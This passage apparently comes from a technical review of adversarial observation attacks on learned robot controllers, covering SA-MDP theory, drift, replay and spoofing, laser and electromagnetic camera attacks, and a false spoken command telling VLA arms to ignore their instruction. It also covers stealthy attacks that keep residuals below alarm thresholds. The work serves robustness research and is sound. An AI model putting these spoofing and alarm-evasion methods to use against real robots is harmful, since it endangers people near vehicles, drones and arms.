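A designer could instead treat the attacker's rule as part of the hidden state and assign a probability to each possible rule. This would give a single, larger POMDP whose solution does well on average over the attackers the designer imagined, but real attackers have no reason to follow the assumed probabilities.

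### Where small norm balls fail

The usual L∞ ball allowed the attacker in the experiment above to shift all 111 components of Ant's state slightly, but none of them far. Satellite spoofing, by contrast, typically moves one sensor's reading a long way and leaves the rest untouched.

Suppose a spoofer shifts a car's satellite position by 0.5 metres per second. After a minute the error is 30 metres. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a perturbation ball with a radius ε of 30 metres extends more than eight lanes to each side, which covers every lane on nearly any road. The car then can't determine its lane from the satellite position, so a sensible designer would use the camera instead. But the same ε also allows the camera's estimate of the lane to be 30 metres wrong, even though the spoofer can't affect the camera, and the car is left with no usable estimate of its lane. Schott and colleagues warn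 that training against an extremely large set of perturbations eventually produces a trivial policy that gives every action the same probability.

Control theory has a more suitable measure for this case, the number of components an attacker must compromise. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on attacks against automated industrial systems, uses this number as a rough guide to how likely an attack is. Under this measure, B(s) could contain every reading that differs from the truth in at most one sensor, however large the difference. The designer should count sensors rather than inputs to the policy, because one false satellite position can enter through several inputs.

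A ball also ignores how errors change over time. The spoofer's error can reach 30 metres but changes by only half a metre per second, whereas the ball allows it to jump from one extreme to the other between two readings. The same problem arises with a badly calibrated sensor that always reads two metres short or always reads two metres long. Because B(s) treats each state separately, the adversary can make the reading short at one point in the corridor and long at the next, so the calculated worst case may be far worse than anything the faulty sensor would cause.

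### Drift, replay and missing readings

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the adversary follows one deterministic rule based only on the present state, and many attacks known in 2020 fitted that assumption. Drift violates it because the error depends on time, and replay violates it because the false reading comes from an earlier moment.

This assumption matters less for a fixed policy that uses only its latest reading. The worst adversary for such a policy is a fixed rule, so drift and replay can do no more harm than that rule as long as the readings stay within B(s). The assumption matters once the controller remembers past readings, because it may then notice a sudden jump but accept a gradual change. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* treats this case as a game and presents an algorithm, which it describes as the first of its kind, for finding approximate equilibria,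 in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy.

Another way to restore the assumption is to add the missing information to the state. For a drift with a known schedule, adding the time is enough. For a replay attack, the state must include the recent past. Suppose a corridor robot has 20 possible positions and the attacker can show it any reading from the last ten steps. The state must then also record whether the robot moved or stood still at each of those steps, which increases the number of states from 20 to as many as 20,480 (20 × 2^10).

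Missing readings need separate treatment from altered ones. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, divide attacks on sensor signals into denial of service, which cuts off access to the readings, and integrity attacks, which change them. The division is less clear in practice. For example, they mention lasers or dirt blinding a car's camera, but the car's controller usually still receives an image.

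The effect of lost readings depends largely on how the controller replaces them. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, consider the common method of repeating the last reading received. If the corridor robot loses its signal at seven metres, its reading stays at seven, so it reaches the door three steps later and rolls past. By then the denial of service has become an integrity attack, with an error that grows by a metre per step.

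An attacker who blocks readings at random may achieve little. Teixeira and colleagues cite a result for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. If such a system stays bounded when its controller receives no new readings, random blocking cannot make it unstable unless the attacker blocks every reading. Operators may also mistake the attack for a poor network connection.

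The SA-MDP is also limited when the robot is still learning, because the model's reward always depends on the true state. Huang and Zhu note that a vehicle may calculate its reward from its GPS distance to the destination, so spoofing corrupts the reward as well as the observation. If a corridor robot rewards itself for a reading of ten metres and its sensor reads two metres short, it would learn to stand at twelve metres and record a full return, whereas the return for the same behaviour would be zero in an SA-MDP.

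### What the attacker knows and can reach

Teixeira and colleagues classify attackers by what they know about the system, which of its data they can read, and which signals they can change or block.

| Attack | Knowledge of the system | Reads its data | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None needed | Yes | None |
| Denial of service | None needed | No | Blocks readings or commands |
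| Replay | None needed | Yes | Replaces readings with recordings |
| Bias injection | Limited | No | Adds an offset that builds up slowly |
| Zero-dynamics attack | Exact model of the physical process | No | Changes commands in a way the sensors don't register |
| Covert attack | Complete | Yes | Changes commands and hides the effects in the readings |

Replay lets an attacker do a lot without understanding the system. Someone who recorded the corridor robot's reading of ten at the door could replay it on the next trip, and the robot would never leave its starting point.

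In bias injection, the error approaches its final value e∞ gradually:

e_{t+1} = βe_t + (1 − β)e∞, with β between 0 and 1.

If β is 0.9 and the final error is −2 metres, the reading is 0.2 metres short after the first step and 1.3 metres short after ten. The error starts like the linear drift and then levels off.

Attackers of learned policies differ in what they know and what they can observe. The universal patterns that Kalra and colleagues tested require the policy's parameters or a similar network, but the attacker needn't read anything while the robot works, because one pattern serves for every image. Wang and colleagues' attacker also has to see the first frames of a task. The optimal adversary in an SA-MDP knows the policy and the dynamics and sees the true state at every step. Anand and colleagues also assume full knowledge by default, as a worst-case benchmark. A guarantee against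 the optimal adversary also covers weaker ones, but it may greatly overestimate the harm they can do.

Control theorists also limit the attacker differently. Teixeira and colleagues require the attack to avoid triggering an alarm, rather than to keep each reading close to the truth. The alarm goes off when the residual, the gap between a reading and the value the controller's model predicted, becomes too large. Their framework would therefore allow a slow drift that carries the reading a long way from the truth while every residual stays small, although a rule confining readings to a small ball around the true state would soon exclude it.

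Some attacks combine false readings with physical interference. Teixeira and colleagues describe an experiment on an irrigation system in which attackers pumped water out while corrupting the water-level measurements. The pumping changes the state and the false measurements change the observation, so neither an SA-MDP nor a robust MDP covers the whole attack.

### Patches and planted objects

Papers describe very different attacks on a robot's surroundings in similar terms. In a survey of reinforcement learning security, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) give the example of an "environmental" attack that falsely inserts a car in front of a self-driving one to change its perception. Schott and colleagues classify moving the other vehicles in a driving simulator as a change to the dynamics. A counterfeit LiDAR echo and a real parked lorry can both make a car detect an obstacle ahead, but only the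 lorry is physically there for the car to hit.

The state is whatever determines what happens next, so we can test whether a planted object changes it by comparing what the same motor commands would do with and without the object. If the robot and everything relevant to its task would end up the same, the object has changed only the observation; otherwise, it has changed the state.

By this test, a sheet of paper with a printed patch changes the observation but not the state of the task, because the same arm movements would still put the bottle into the pot. The camera works correctly. A spotlight or a sticker on a stop sign also changes the observation and not the task, because the car must still stop.

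Yang and colleagues' textured sphere can disrupt a robot arm both through its texture and as a physical obstruction. It is six centimetres across, and an arm that knocks into it may miss its target or push another object aside. Testing a plain sphere of the same size in the same place would show how much of the harm comes from each.

Patches fit the SA-MDP only loosely, even when they change only the observation. In the original definition, the adversary shows the controller another state, but a photograph of a table with a patch on it doesn't match any state of the table without one, so the designer has to let B(s) contain altered images. The SA-MDP adversary can also choose a new false observation at every step, whereas an attacker who plants a patch chooses it once, and the same patch has to work from every angle. A set of POMDPs, one for each possible patch, describes this more closely,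 with the attacker picking one before the robot starts.

Whether an opponent changes the state or only the observation affects how hard the learning problem is. Zhang and colleagues note that when an opponent acts on the environment by a fixed rule, the controller still faces an ordinary MDP. A car can then learn to drive around parked lorries in the usual way. If the obstacle is a fake echo, the car faces a POMDP and may need its past readings or another sensor to tell that the road is clear.

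## Which corruptions do most harm to real robots?

A worst-case guarantee doesn't distinguish between a blinded camera and a striped image if B(s) contains both, but a real robot may cope with one and not the other. To find out which corruptions do most harm, researchers have to corrupt the same robot's sensors in several ways and count the failures. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for VLA models in *Phantom Menace*, with six attacks on cameras and two on microphones.

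### Eight attacks on four models

Three of the camera attacks remove detail. Laser light blinds the camera, sound blurs the image by disturbing the stabiliser, and electromagnetic interference truncates the image, so some lines disappear and others move into the gap. The other three add a projected picture, coloured stripes from a laser, or coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference. One microphone attack drowns out the spoken instruction, and the other adds a false command to ignore it and stay still. The attacker knows nothing about the model.

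The researchers first simulated the attacks in software, with weak, medium and strong versions of the camera attacks. They tested OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast on the four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks. Spatial tasks vary the positions of identical objects, and Object tasks require the robot to pick out different items. Goal tasks change only what the robot should do, and Long tasks have several stages. The team then attacked a real Franka arm that used an external camera, a wrist camera and a microphone. Each model had ten trials per condition on one task, picking up a block and placing it.

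The percentages in the table are average success rates across the four groups of simulated tasks, under the strong version of each camera attack. The fractions show successes on the real arm.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5/10 | 97%, 8/10 | 94%, 10/10 | 86%, 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0/10 | 48%, 0/10 | 53%, 0/10 | 61%, 0/10 |
| Blur | 0%, 0/10 | 45%, 0/10 | 61%, 1/10 | 68%, 0/10 |
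| Truncation | 2%, 0/10 | 66%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 |
| Laser stripes | 6%, 0/10 | 83%, 0/10 | 76%, 3/10 | 78%, 0/10 |
| Projected picture | 39%, 0/10 | 93%, 1/10 | 91%, 1/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 46%, 0/10 | 96%, 0/10 | 93%, 6/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Missing instruction | 0%, 0/10 | 62%, 7/10 | 18%, 0/10 | 38%, 3/10 |
| False command | 47%, 3/10 | 2%, 0/10 | 78%, 9/10 | 86%, 9/10 |

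Under strong laser blinding, OpenVLA never completed a simulated task, while π0 still completed between 24% of the Long tasks and 78% of the Object tasks. All four models' average scores without an attack match those in *LIBERO-Plus* to a tenth of a point, so at least one of the two papers probably reused published scores. A difference of a point or two from the baseline is therefore weak evidence of an attack's effect.

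### Lost detail and lost instructions

Lu and colleagues conclude that blinding, blur and truncation do the most harm because they destroy visual information, whereas stripes and projections usually leave objects recognisable. The averages across the four models support this. Success in simulation was 88% without an attack, 73% under strong attacks that add a pattern and 46% under strong attacks that remove detail. But laser stripes harmed π0 and π0-fast about as much as truncation did, perhaps because a bright enough stripe saturates the pixels beneath it and so removes detail too.

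The type of task also matters, but its effect differs between models. Under strong blinding, OpenVLA-OFT completed 88% of the Spatial tasks but only 6% of the Object tasks, while π0 completed 57% of the Spatial tasks and 78% of the Object tasks. The π0 results suggest that OpenVLA-OFT's gap does not arise simply because telling items apart takes more detail than locating them.

In simulation, the missing instruction did more harm on average than any camera attack. The effect was greatest on Goal tasks, where the scene doesn't reveal what the robot should do, and no model completed more than about 10% of them. On Object tasks, where the scene identifies the task, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 98% of the time, but π0 fell to 27% and OpenVLA to zero. Ambiguous scenes therefore don't explain all of the harm. A missing instruction may also be so unlike the training data that it disrupts the model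 even when the images are sufficient.

OpenVLA-OFT was the most vulnerable to the false command. It has a component that makes its use of the images depend more strongly on the instruction, and Lu and colleagues think this also made it more likely to follow the attacker's command. The π0 models mostly carried on with the original task. That protects them from this attack, but it could be a fault if a person really asked them to stop.

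Success rates also don't distinguish between harmful and harmless failures. A robot that obeys the command to stay still has failed its task but probably hurt nobody. On the real arm, the attacks made the gripper open and drop an object, drove the arm into its surroundings, made it grasp the wrong item or caused erratic movement. Lu and colleagues show examples of all four but don't report how often each happened.

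### Does the simulation match the real arm?

The researchers report that their simulated and physical results align strongly, which is true for the microphone attacks. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 62% of the time in simulation and in seven of ten real trials, and the results for the other models are similarly close. One reason may be that a speech recogniser turns the sound into text before the model receives it. The simulation can therefore reproduce a missing instruction or an added sentence almost exactly, however the attacker produced it.

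Under the camera attacks, the models succeeded far less often on the real arm than in simulation. The real arm succeeded in 12 of 240 trials, or 5%, while the average under the strong simulated attacks was 59%. Under strong truncation, π0 completed between 45% and 95% of tasks in simulation, depending on the group, but none of its ten real trials. With a projected picture, it completed 77% to 98% in simulation and one of ten on the arm. Electromagnetic stripes barely affected OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, but it failed every real trial with them.

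Chance is unlikely to explain such gaps. If π0's true success rate under truncation were 45%, the lowest it scored in simulation, ten failures in a row would happen only about once in 400 experiments. The simulated attacks may have been too mild. The software simulated laser blinding by blending a recorded laser pattern with the original image, so even the strong version left a faint copy of the scene, whereas a pixel saturated by a real laser retains no trace of it. Real interference can also flicker or disturb the timing of the images. The researchers used settings found in simulation for the physical tests, but a blending weight in software has no exact physical equivalent.

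The models may also have been more fragile than those trained for LIBERO because the researchers adapted them to the real arm with only an hour of demonstrations. The wrist camera is another possible cause. The paper doesn't specify whether each physical attack reached one camera or both, and a second camera helps little if the same light blinds both.

Ten trials are enough to show that these attacks can stop all four models, but not to rank the attacks. Nineteen of the 24 camera results are zero successes in ten, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. OpenVLA's fall from five successes to three under the false command could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues tested the printed patch in 50 trials, which gives a firmer estimate. The six successes put the true rate between about 5% and 24%. Neither experiment covers more than two tasks on a real arm.

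### Training on attacked images

Lu and colleagues also retrained the models on data in which 30% of the examples contained simulated camera attacks of random type and intensity, then tested the retrained models against medium-strength attacks. OpenVLA's average success under the six attacks rose from 28% to 51%. Its largest gain was against blur, from almost zero to 44%, but its success under truncation was still only 16%. OpenVLA-OFT improved from 68% to 97% against blur. The π0 models gained little because medium attacks had hardly harmed them before retraining.

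The researchers put the performance loss on clean images at about 3%. Their table shows a smaller average loss of 1.4 percentage points across the four models, although OpenVLA lost nearly three. π0 lost much more on Long tasks, falling from 85% to 77%.

The paper presents the result as robustness to corruptions unlike the training data, but the models were tested on the same six attacks they had just been trained on. A fairer test would leave one attack out of training and use it only for evaluation. The paper also gives no results for the retrained models on the real arm. The medium attacks barely affected π0 in simulation, but it failed 49 of 60 trials under the physical attacks, so an improvement in simulation doesn't show that the real robot would work.

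### Walking robots

Much smaller errors can make a walking robot fall. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked the same ANYmal controller that had completed the hike in the Alps. They used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that changed two of the controller's inputs, the body's orientation and the user's walking command. With orientation errors of up to three degrees, the adversary made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, in simulation and in reality. The researchers stopped the real trials just before the robot hit the floor. The attack failed when the errors were limited to two degrees.

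The researchers compared the robot's own estimate of its orientation with an external measurement and found natural errors of almost three degrees on flat indoor ground. These errors didn't make the robot fall, because they didn't come in a damaging sequence or coincide with malicious commands. Within the limits that the researchers had set, false orientation, false commands and small pushes on the feet each failed alone, but any two together succeeded in simulation.

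Such sequences are hard to find by ordinary testing. In simulation, a simpler walking policy kept the robot upright through 1,000 trials with each of four kinds of standard push, but a learned adversary using pushes of limited force toppled it every time. The researchers also gave 100 people with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple it with a joystick, and three succeeded.

The adversary's goal also mattered. When the researchers set it to minimise the controller's reward, as in an SA-MDP, it made the robot walk badly but not fall, because a fall gave a reward of zero and the penalties for bad walking could lower the reward further. To produce falls, they had to reward the adversary for them directly. A worst-case return therefore measures safety only if the reward function gives the most dangerous outcomes the lowest rewards.

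Further training, with the learned adversary replacing the usual random disturbances 5% of the time, removed much of the weakness. New adversaries then failed even with orientation errors of up to five degrees, and the robot still followed commands about as accurately as before.

### Learned drone flight

In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared false readings from five sensors on a simulated four-rotor drone. An ordinary reinforcement learning controller crashed in every run when its satellite position readings drifted or its gyroscope readings oscillated. They counted a run as a crash if the drone left preset safety limits, even if it didn't hit the ground.

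The researchers then tested three more robust designs. A hybrid switches between a learned policy and a conventional stabilising controller. An adversarially trained policy learns against an opponent that disturbs it. ARMOR uses a teacher and a student, much as ANYmal's training did. The teacher receives the identity of the false sensor and the size of its error, while the student receives only the last 200 sensor readings. Success means finishing within five metres of the goal.

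| False sensor | Hybrid, success | Hybrid, crashes | Adversarial training, success | ARMOR, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | 40% | 50% | 82% | 87% |
| Gyroscope | 32% | 60% | 78% | 83% |
| Accelerometer | 30% | 50% | 80% | 83% |
| Optical flow (camera measuring drift) | 46% | 30% | 83% | 90% |
| Compass | 62% | 15% | 92% | 94% |

The other two designs never crashed in these tests. For all three, compass errors did the least harm and inertial errors the most. However, the attacks differed in size, pattern and duration, so the table ranks these particular attacks rather than the sensors. Han and Kim compared the two inertial sensors more carefully by matching the initial effects of the errors. They found the gyroscope error far more harmful.

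Although they stayed within the same limits, slow changes in the satellite position caused new problems. The adversarially trained policy succeeded in 63% of these runs and crashed in 18%. ARMOR still avoided crashes, but its average deviation grew from 0.1 to 3.2 metres. The hybrid did better than against the ordinary satellite attack, so slow drift isn't worse for every controller.

Training against attacks on one sensor didn't prepare the adversarially trained policy for attacks on another. After training only on satellite attacks, it never succeeded against gyroscope attacks, while ARMOR succeeded in 60% of runs. ARMOR's success rate fell to 50% when both the gyroscope and accelerometer gave false readings. Dash and colleagues used one drone model in one simulator, and they list tests on other robots and real hardware as future work.

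A false position can endanger other aircraft too. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) studies small drones that keep apart by broadcasting their positions. In dense simulated traffic, policies trained against worst-case errors had almost no collisions at corruption levels of up to 35%, and did better than a policy trained without such errors. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* describes a subtler spoofing attack that draws drones towards obstacles but still lets them reach their destinations. The number of completed missions would therefore not reveal the danger, so the researchers measured the difference between each drone's perceived and true clearance.

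### Learned driving

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested Transfuser and Interfuser, two neural networks that turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, in the CARLA driving simulator. The attacks corrupted only the cameras, with blur, electromagnetic distortion or changes designed to add ghost objects, while LiDAR and the other sensors kept working. The driving score still fell by up to 99%, and attacks on only some of the frames were enough to cause catastrophic failures.

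The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finished the route but hit seven pedestrians would score less than 1%. A very low score can therefore come from repeated collisions or from getting stuck near the start, which are not equally dangerous. The tests used a single 1.1-kilometre route with heavy traffic.

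False LiDAR objects can cause a crash by making a car brake. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a simulated mirror created a phantom obstacle, the car stopped, and the vehicle behind hit it at high speed. The car used CARLA's standard driving program rather than a learned policy. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) covers cars that share LiDAR data. By falsifying the position attached to the shared data, the attacker caused needless braking on 9 of 12 simulated roads. A more dangerous version of the attack made a stopped vehicle appear outside the lane on the victim's map. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 cases, and in the worst case it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second from a collision.

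Many other driving results come from recorded journeys, in which the planner's output does not move the car. These tests can make severe corruption look almost harmless. The planner in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) had a collision rate of 0.09% with normal images and 1.83%, 20 times as high, when every image was blank. A car driving with blank images would surely do far worse, because each error would change its position and add to the next. The distance between the planned and recorded paths can also be misleading. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), the planners UniAD and VAD stayed close to the recorded path with corrupted camera and LiDAR data but did poorly on collisions.

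### What decides the harm

Having a second source of the same information probably matters most. OpenVLA-OFT and the π0 models use several cameras, and all of them resisted simulated image attacks better than OpenVLA. The models also differ in design and training, which could explain some of the gap, but the *LIBERO-Plus* tests of OpenVLA-OFT with and without its wrist camera also suggest that the extra camera helps. Stored information can serve as a second source too. *PriorEye* (2026) gives a driving model stored visual information about its location, which faults in the car's own sensors don't affect. This made the model more robust to several kinds of simulated corruption of the front camera's images.

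On a real WidowX arm, a patch reduced OpenVLA's successes from 19 of 20 to 5 of 20, according to *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026). A defence that compared the arm's position in the image with its joint-sensor readings raised the number to 16. However, an extra sensor helps only if it measures what the first one has lost. LiDAR can locate a lorry but can't tell whether a traffic light is red, which may be one reason why it didn't protect the cars in Sahu and colleagues' tests. A drone usually has no second measurement of its rotation rate.

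The *speed at which errors feed back through motion* determines how long the robot has to recover. A body balancing above its feet behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, whose lean grows in proportion to

e^(t√(g/h)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h the height of the body. With h at half a metre, the lean doubles about every 0.16 seconds, so a correction that comes half a second late has to deal with a lean about nine times as large. A car with a heading error of one degree at 72 km/h moves sideways by 35 centimetres per second, which leaves it a few seconds before it crosses into the next lane. An arm bolted to a table can usually stop without falling over, unless it is carrying something fragile or is close to a person.

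Small losses compound with *task length*. If each stage of an eight-stage task succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 92% of the time. At 90% per stage, it succeeds only 43% of the time. Strong truncation lowered π0's success rate from 97% to 95% on the Spatial tasks and from 85% to 45% on the Long tasks. The Long tasks may also contain harder movements, so length may not explain all of the difference.

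A *conventional inner controller* can limit the damage by blocking extreme commands. If it limits an arm's hand to ten centimetres per second, and an operator needs a second to press the stop button, the hand moves at most ten centimetres in that time. Such limits don't help when a wrong command falls within them. The policies that Shi and colleagues attacked choose joint positions or step rhythm and leave the motors to simpler controllers, but the robot still lost its balance. Dash and colleagues' drone crashed in all of the satellite attacks with the plain learned controller, and in half of them with the hybrid that includes a conventional stabiliser. The stabiliser can still be misled if it uses the same false reading, as the conventional autopilot was when its gyroscope was wrong.

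### A ranking by machine

The ranking below compares corruptions of the same machine's observations by how likely each is to cause a serious failure once it occurs. It doesn't account for how often they occur. If it did, low sun would rank far above laser attacks for any car. Nobody has tested all of these corruptions at comparable strengths, so several positions depend on reasoning from the factors above.

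| Machine | Rank | Corruption | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 1 | Images lost in every camera, or a displaced main camera | Experiment: real arm for lost images, simulation for the displaced camera |
| Robot arm | 2 | Patches, stripes and projected pictures | Experiment: harm on real arms, order mostly from simulation |
| Robot arm | 3 | Missing or false instruction | Experiment for the harm, reasoning for the rank |
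| Legged robot | 1 | False orientation combined with false commands | Experiment: simulation and real robot |
| Legged robot | 2 | Wrong terrain map | Experiment: real robot |
| Legged robot | 3 | False satellite position | Reasoning |
| Drone | 1 | False rotation rate | Experiment: mostly simulation |
| Drone | 2 | False satellite position | Experiment: simulation |
| Drone | 3 | False compass heading | Experiment: simulation, unequal attacks |
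| Road vehicle | 1 | Real obstacle missing from the observation | Reasoning, with some support from simulation and crash reports |
| Road vehicle | 2 | Slow sideways drift in position | Reasoning |
| Road vehicle | 3 | Invented obstacle | Experiment for the harm, reasoning for the rank |

For arms, the instruction ranks last even though losing it did so much harm in simulation, because a designer can easily make a robot wait until it receives one. A false instruction would deserve to rank higher if it sent the arm towards a person instead of telling it to stay still.

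For legged robots, the top of the ranking is unusually well supported because both results concern the same ANYmal controller. It could walk by touch when the terrain map was wrong, but it had no comparable substitute for its sense of which way was up. A false satellite position should mainly send such a robot to the wrong place, although that could be just as serious near a cliff.

The drone ranking omits the accelerometer because the evidence on it conflicts. Dash and colleagues found it among the most harmful sensors to corrupt, but in Han and Kim's tests corrupting it caused a deviation of only about two metres. The two studies used different controllers and different attacks, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

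For road vehicles, the most harmful corruption is one that hides a real obstacle, because the car may hit it at full speed. A false obstacle does almost no harm on an empty road, but on a busy motorway it could be as deadly as a hidden one.

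## What do corrupted observations break in policy learning?

Many of the robots in these experiments had learned from correct observations, so an obvious remedy is to train them on false ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a single policy that earns the highest possible return from every starting state. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, there is always such a policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. When an adversary controls the observations, such a policy may not exist.

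### Evaluating a policy under attack

Measuring how badly a given policy can fail is the easier problem. If the policy π and the adversary ν both stay fixed, the controller behaves like one that reads correct states and follows the policy π(a|ν(s)), so the usual methods for computing returns apply. If only π stays fixed, its return under the worst adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|s̃) Σ_s' p(s'|s,a)[R(s,a,s') + γṼ(s')].

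This is the attacker's equation with the signs reversed. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proved that the right-hand side is a contraction, which means that for any two guesses for Ṽ, the largest gap between the results is at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses. Repeatedly applying the formula, starting from zero for every state, therefore converges to the true worst-case return. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 22 rounds when γ is 0.9 and about 230 when γ is 0.99.

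The calculation needs a policy to start from. Finding the best policy is much harder, because the worst adversary changes whenever the policy does.

### An example with three states

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the difficulty with three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃. In each of them the controller can stay or move, and moving leads from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃ and from S₃ back to S₁. The controller earns a reward of 1 for moving out of S₁ and for staying in S₂ or S₃, and otherwise nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100. (The list of transitions printed in the paper's appendix conflicts with its results. This version produces the values that the researchers report.)

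With correct observations, the best policy is to move in S₁ and stay in the other two states, which earns 100 from any state. The adversary can show the controller any of the three states at any time. In S₁ it shows S₂, so the controller stays and earns nothing. In S₂ and S₃ it shows S₁, so the controller moves and earns nothing. This policy's return therefore falls from 100 to zero in every state.

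Six of the eight deterministic policies stay when they observe some states and move when they observe others, so the adversary can always cause the wrong action, and these policies earn zero. The other two ignore the observation. Always staying earns 100 from S₂ or S₃ but nothing from S₁, and always moving earns a reward on every third step, for a return of about 33.

A controller that chooses its action by coin toss at every step earns 50 from every state, whatever the adversary shows it. No deterministic policy does as well from S₁, but always staying earns 100 from S₂ and S₃. To match that, a policy must stay when it sees S₂ or S₃, and also when it sees S₁, because the adversary can show it S₁ while it is in S₂ or S₃. A policy that always stays earns nothing from S₁, so no memoryless policy is best from all three states.

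The coin can also be improved. Because the adversary could show the same state at every step, reacting to the observation never helps in the worst case, so the designer only has to choose one probability of moving. The best probability when starting from S₁ is about 0.1. The table gives worst-case returns, and its last column averages them over the three starting states.

| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ | Average |
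|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for correct observations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Move half the time | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move one time in ten | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 63.3 |

With memory, a controller that knows it starts in S₁ could move once and then stay forever, earning 100 even though every observation is useless.

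### Averaging over starting states

If no policy is best from every state, a designer can ask for the best average instead. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, propose choosing the policy that maximises

Σ_s P₀(s)Ṽ(s),

where P₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s. They consider several controllers working together, each with its own adversary, and a single controller is the simplest case. They prove that a best policy in this sense always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite. Roughly, the worst-case return changes smoothly as the designer adjusts the policy's probabilities, and a smooth function of probabilities, which can only range from 0 to 1, must reach a maximum somewhere.

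The drawback of this repair is that the best policy depends on how often each starting state occurs. In the three-state example, if all three starting states are equally likely, the best policy is always to stay, and a robot that starts in S₁ earns nothing. If the robot always starts in S₁, the best policy is to move one time in ten. The designer must therefore know these frequencies, and the resulting policy may perform badly from a rare starting state. That may be acceptable if a cart sometimes fails to deliver a parcel, but not if the rare starting state is a car already skidding.

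Han and colleagues also trained policies this way in simulation. In one task, three controllers had to work together to cover three landmarks. A standard method scored −389 with correct observations. With a learned adversary, it scored −538 and the new method scored −401. The adversary was trained alongside the new method's policies, and one trained from scratch against the finished policies might do more harm.

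### A bound on the loss

A designer who can't find the best policy may still want to know how much an adversary can take from the one at hand. The 2020 paper gives an upper limit. If V(s) is the policy's return with correct observations, then

max_s [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

where the maximum on the right covers every state s and every ŝ in B(s). D_TV is the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities, half the sum of their absolute differences. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The constant is

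α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

This constant is very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.9, α is 182, but every return lies between −10 and 10, so no adversary could reduce it by more than 20. The bound is therefore useless once the action probabilities differ by more than about 0.11. With γ at 0.99, α is 19,802 and the largest possible loss is 200, so the bound becomes useless above a difference of about 0.01. If a false reading raises the probability of braking from 50% to 52%, the bound on the loss is 396, nearly twice the largest possible loss.

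For a deterministic policy, the distance is either 0 or 1. In the corridor, a ten-centimetre error at the door changes the action, and the bound allows a loss of up to 182, although the robot loses only 10. The bound also compares a policy's performance under attack only with the same policy's performance without one. The coin-tossing controller has a distance of zero and loses nothing under attack, but it never earned more than half of the available reward.

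Even so, the formula suggests training the policy to keep its actions similar for all observations in B(s). Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the training of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For each state the robot visits, the penalty grows with the largest change in the action that any allowed observation could cause. A neural network is too complicated to calculate this change exactly, so they either searched for an observation that causes a large change or calculated an upper limit. For policies that choose from a short list of actions, as in Atari games, the penalty instead discourages any change in the preferred action.

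A simulated humanoid robot trained in the ordinary way scored 5,271 with correct readings and 884 under the strongest attack available in 2020. When trained with the penalty, it scored 6,624 with correct readings and 6,074 under the strongest attack. In the video game Pong, attacks lowered an ordinary policy's score from a perfect 21 to the worst possible, −21, but didn't affect a policy trained with the penalty. The researchers could guarantee that no perturbation within the limit would change any of that policy's actions in the games they recorded. In RoadRunner, a more complicated game, the guarantee covered only 47.5% of actions.

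Mixing attacked observations into the training data was simpler but often ruined the policy. The humanoid attacked at half of its training steps scored only 234 even with correct readings. A year later, the same group introduced learned adversaries much stronger than those attacks, so the 2020 scores under attack are probably too high.

### When the ordinary best policy is already robust

The three-state example suggests that making a controller robust must reduce its performance when its readings are correct, and some later results are consistent with this. In the 2021 tests, the penalty reduced the HalfCheetah robot's return with correct readings from 7,117 to 3,632. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that the two goals mostly do not conflict. They restrict the adversary to false states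 that have the same best action as the true one. They prove that, under this condition, the ordinary best policy is also the best policy under attack, whatever the starting state, and that it needs neither memory nor randomness. The proof is simple in outline, because a controller that chooses the best action for the false state also chooses the best action for the true one.

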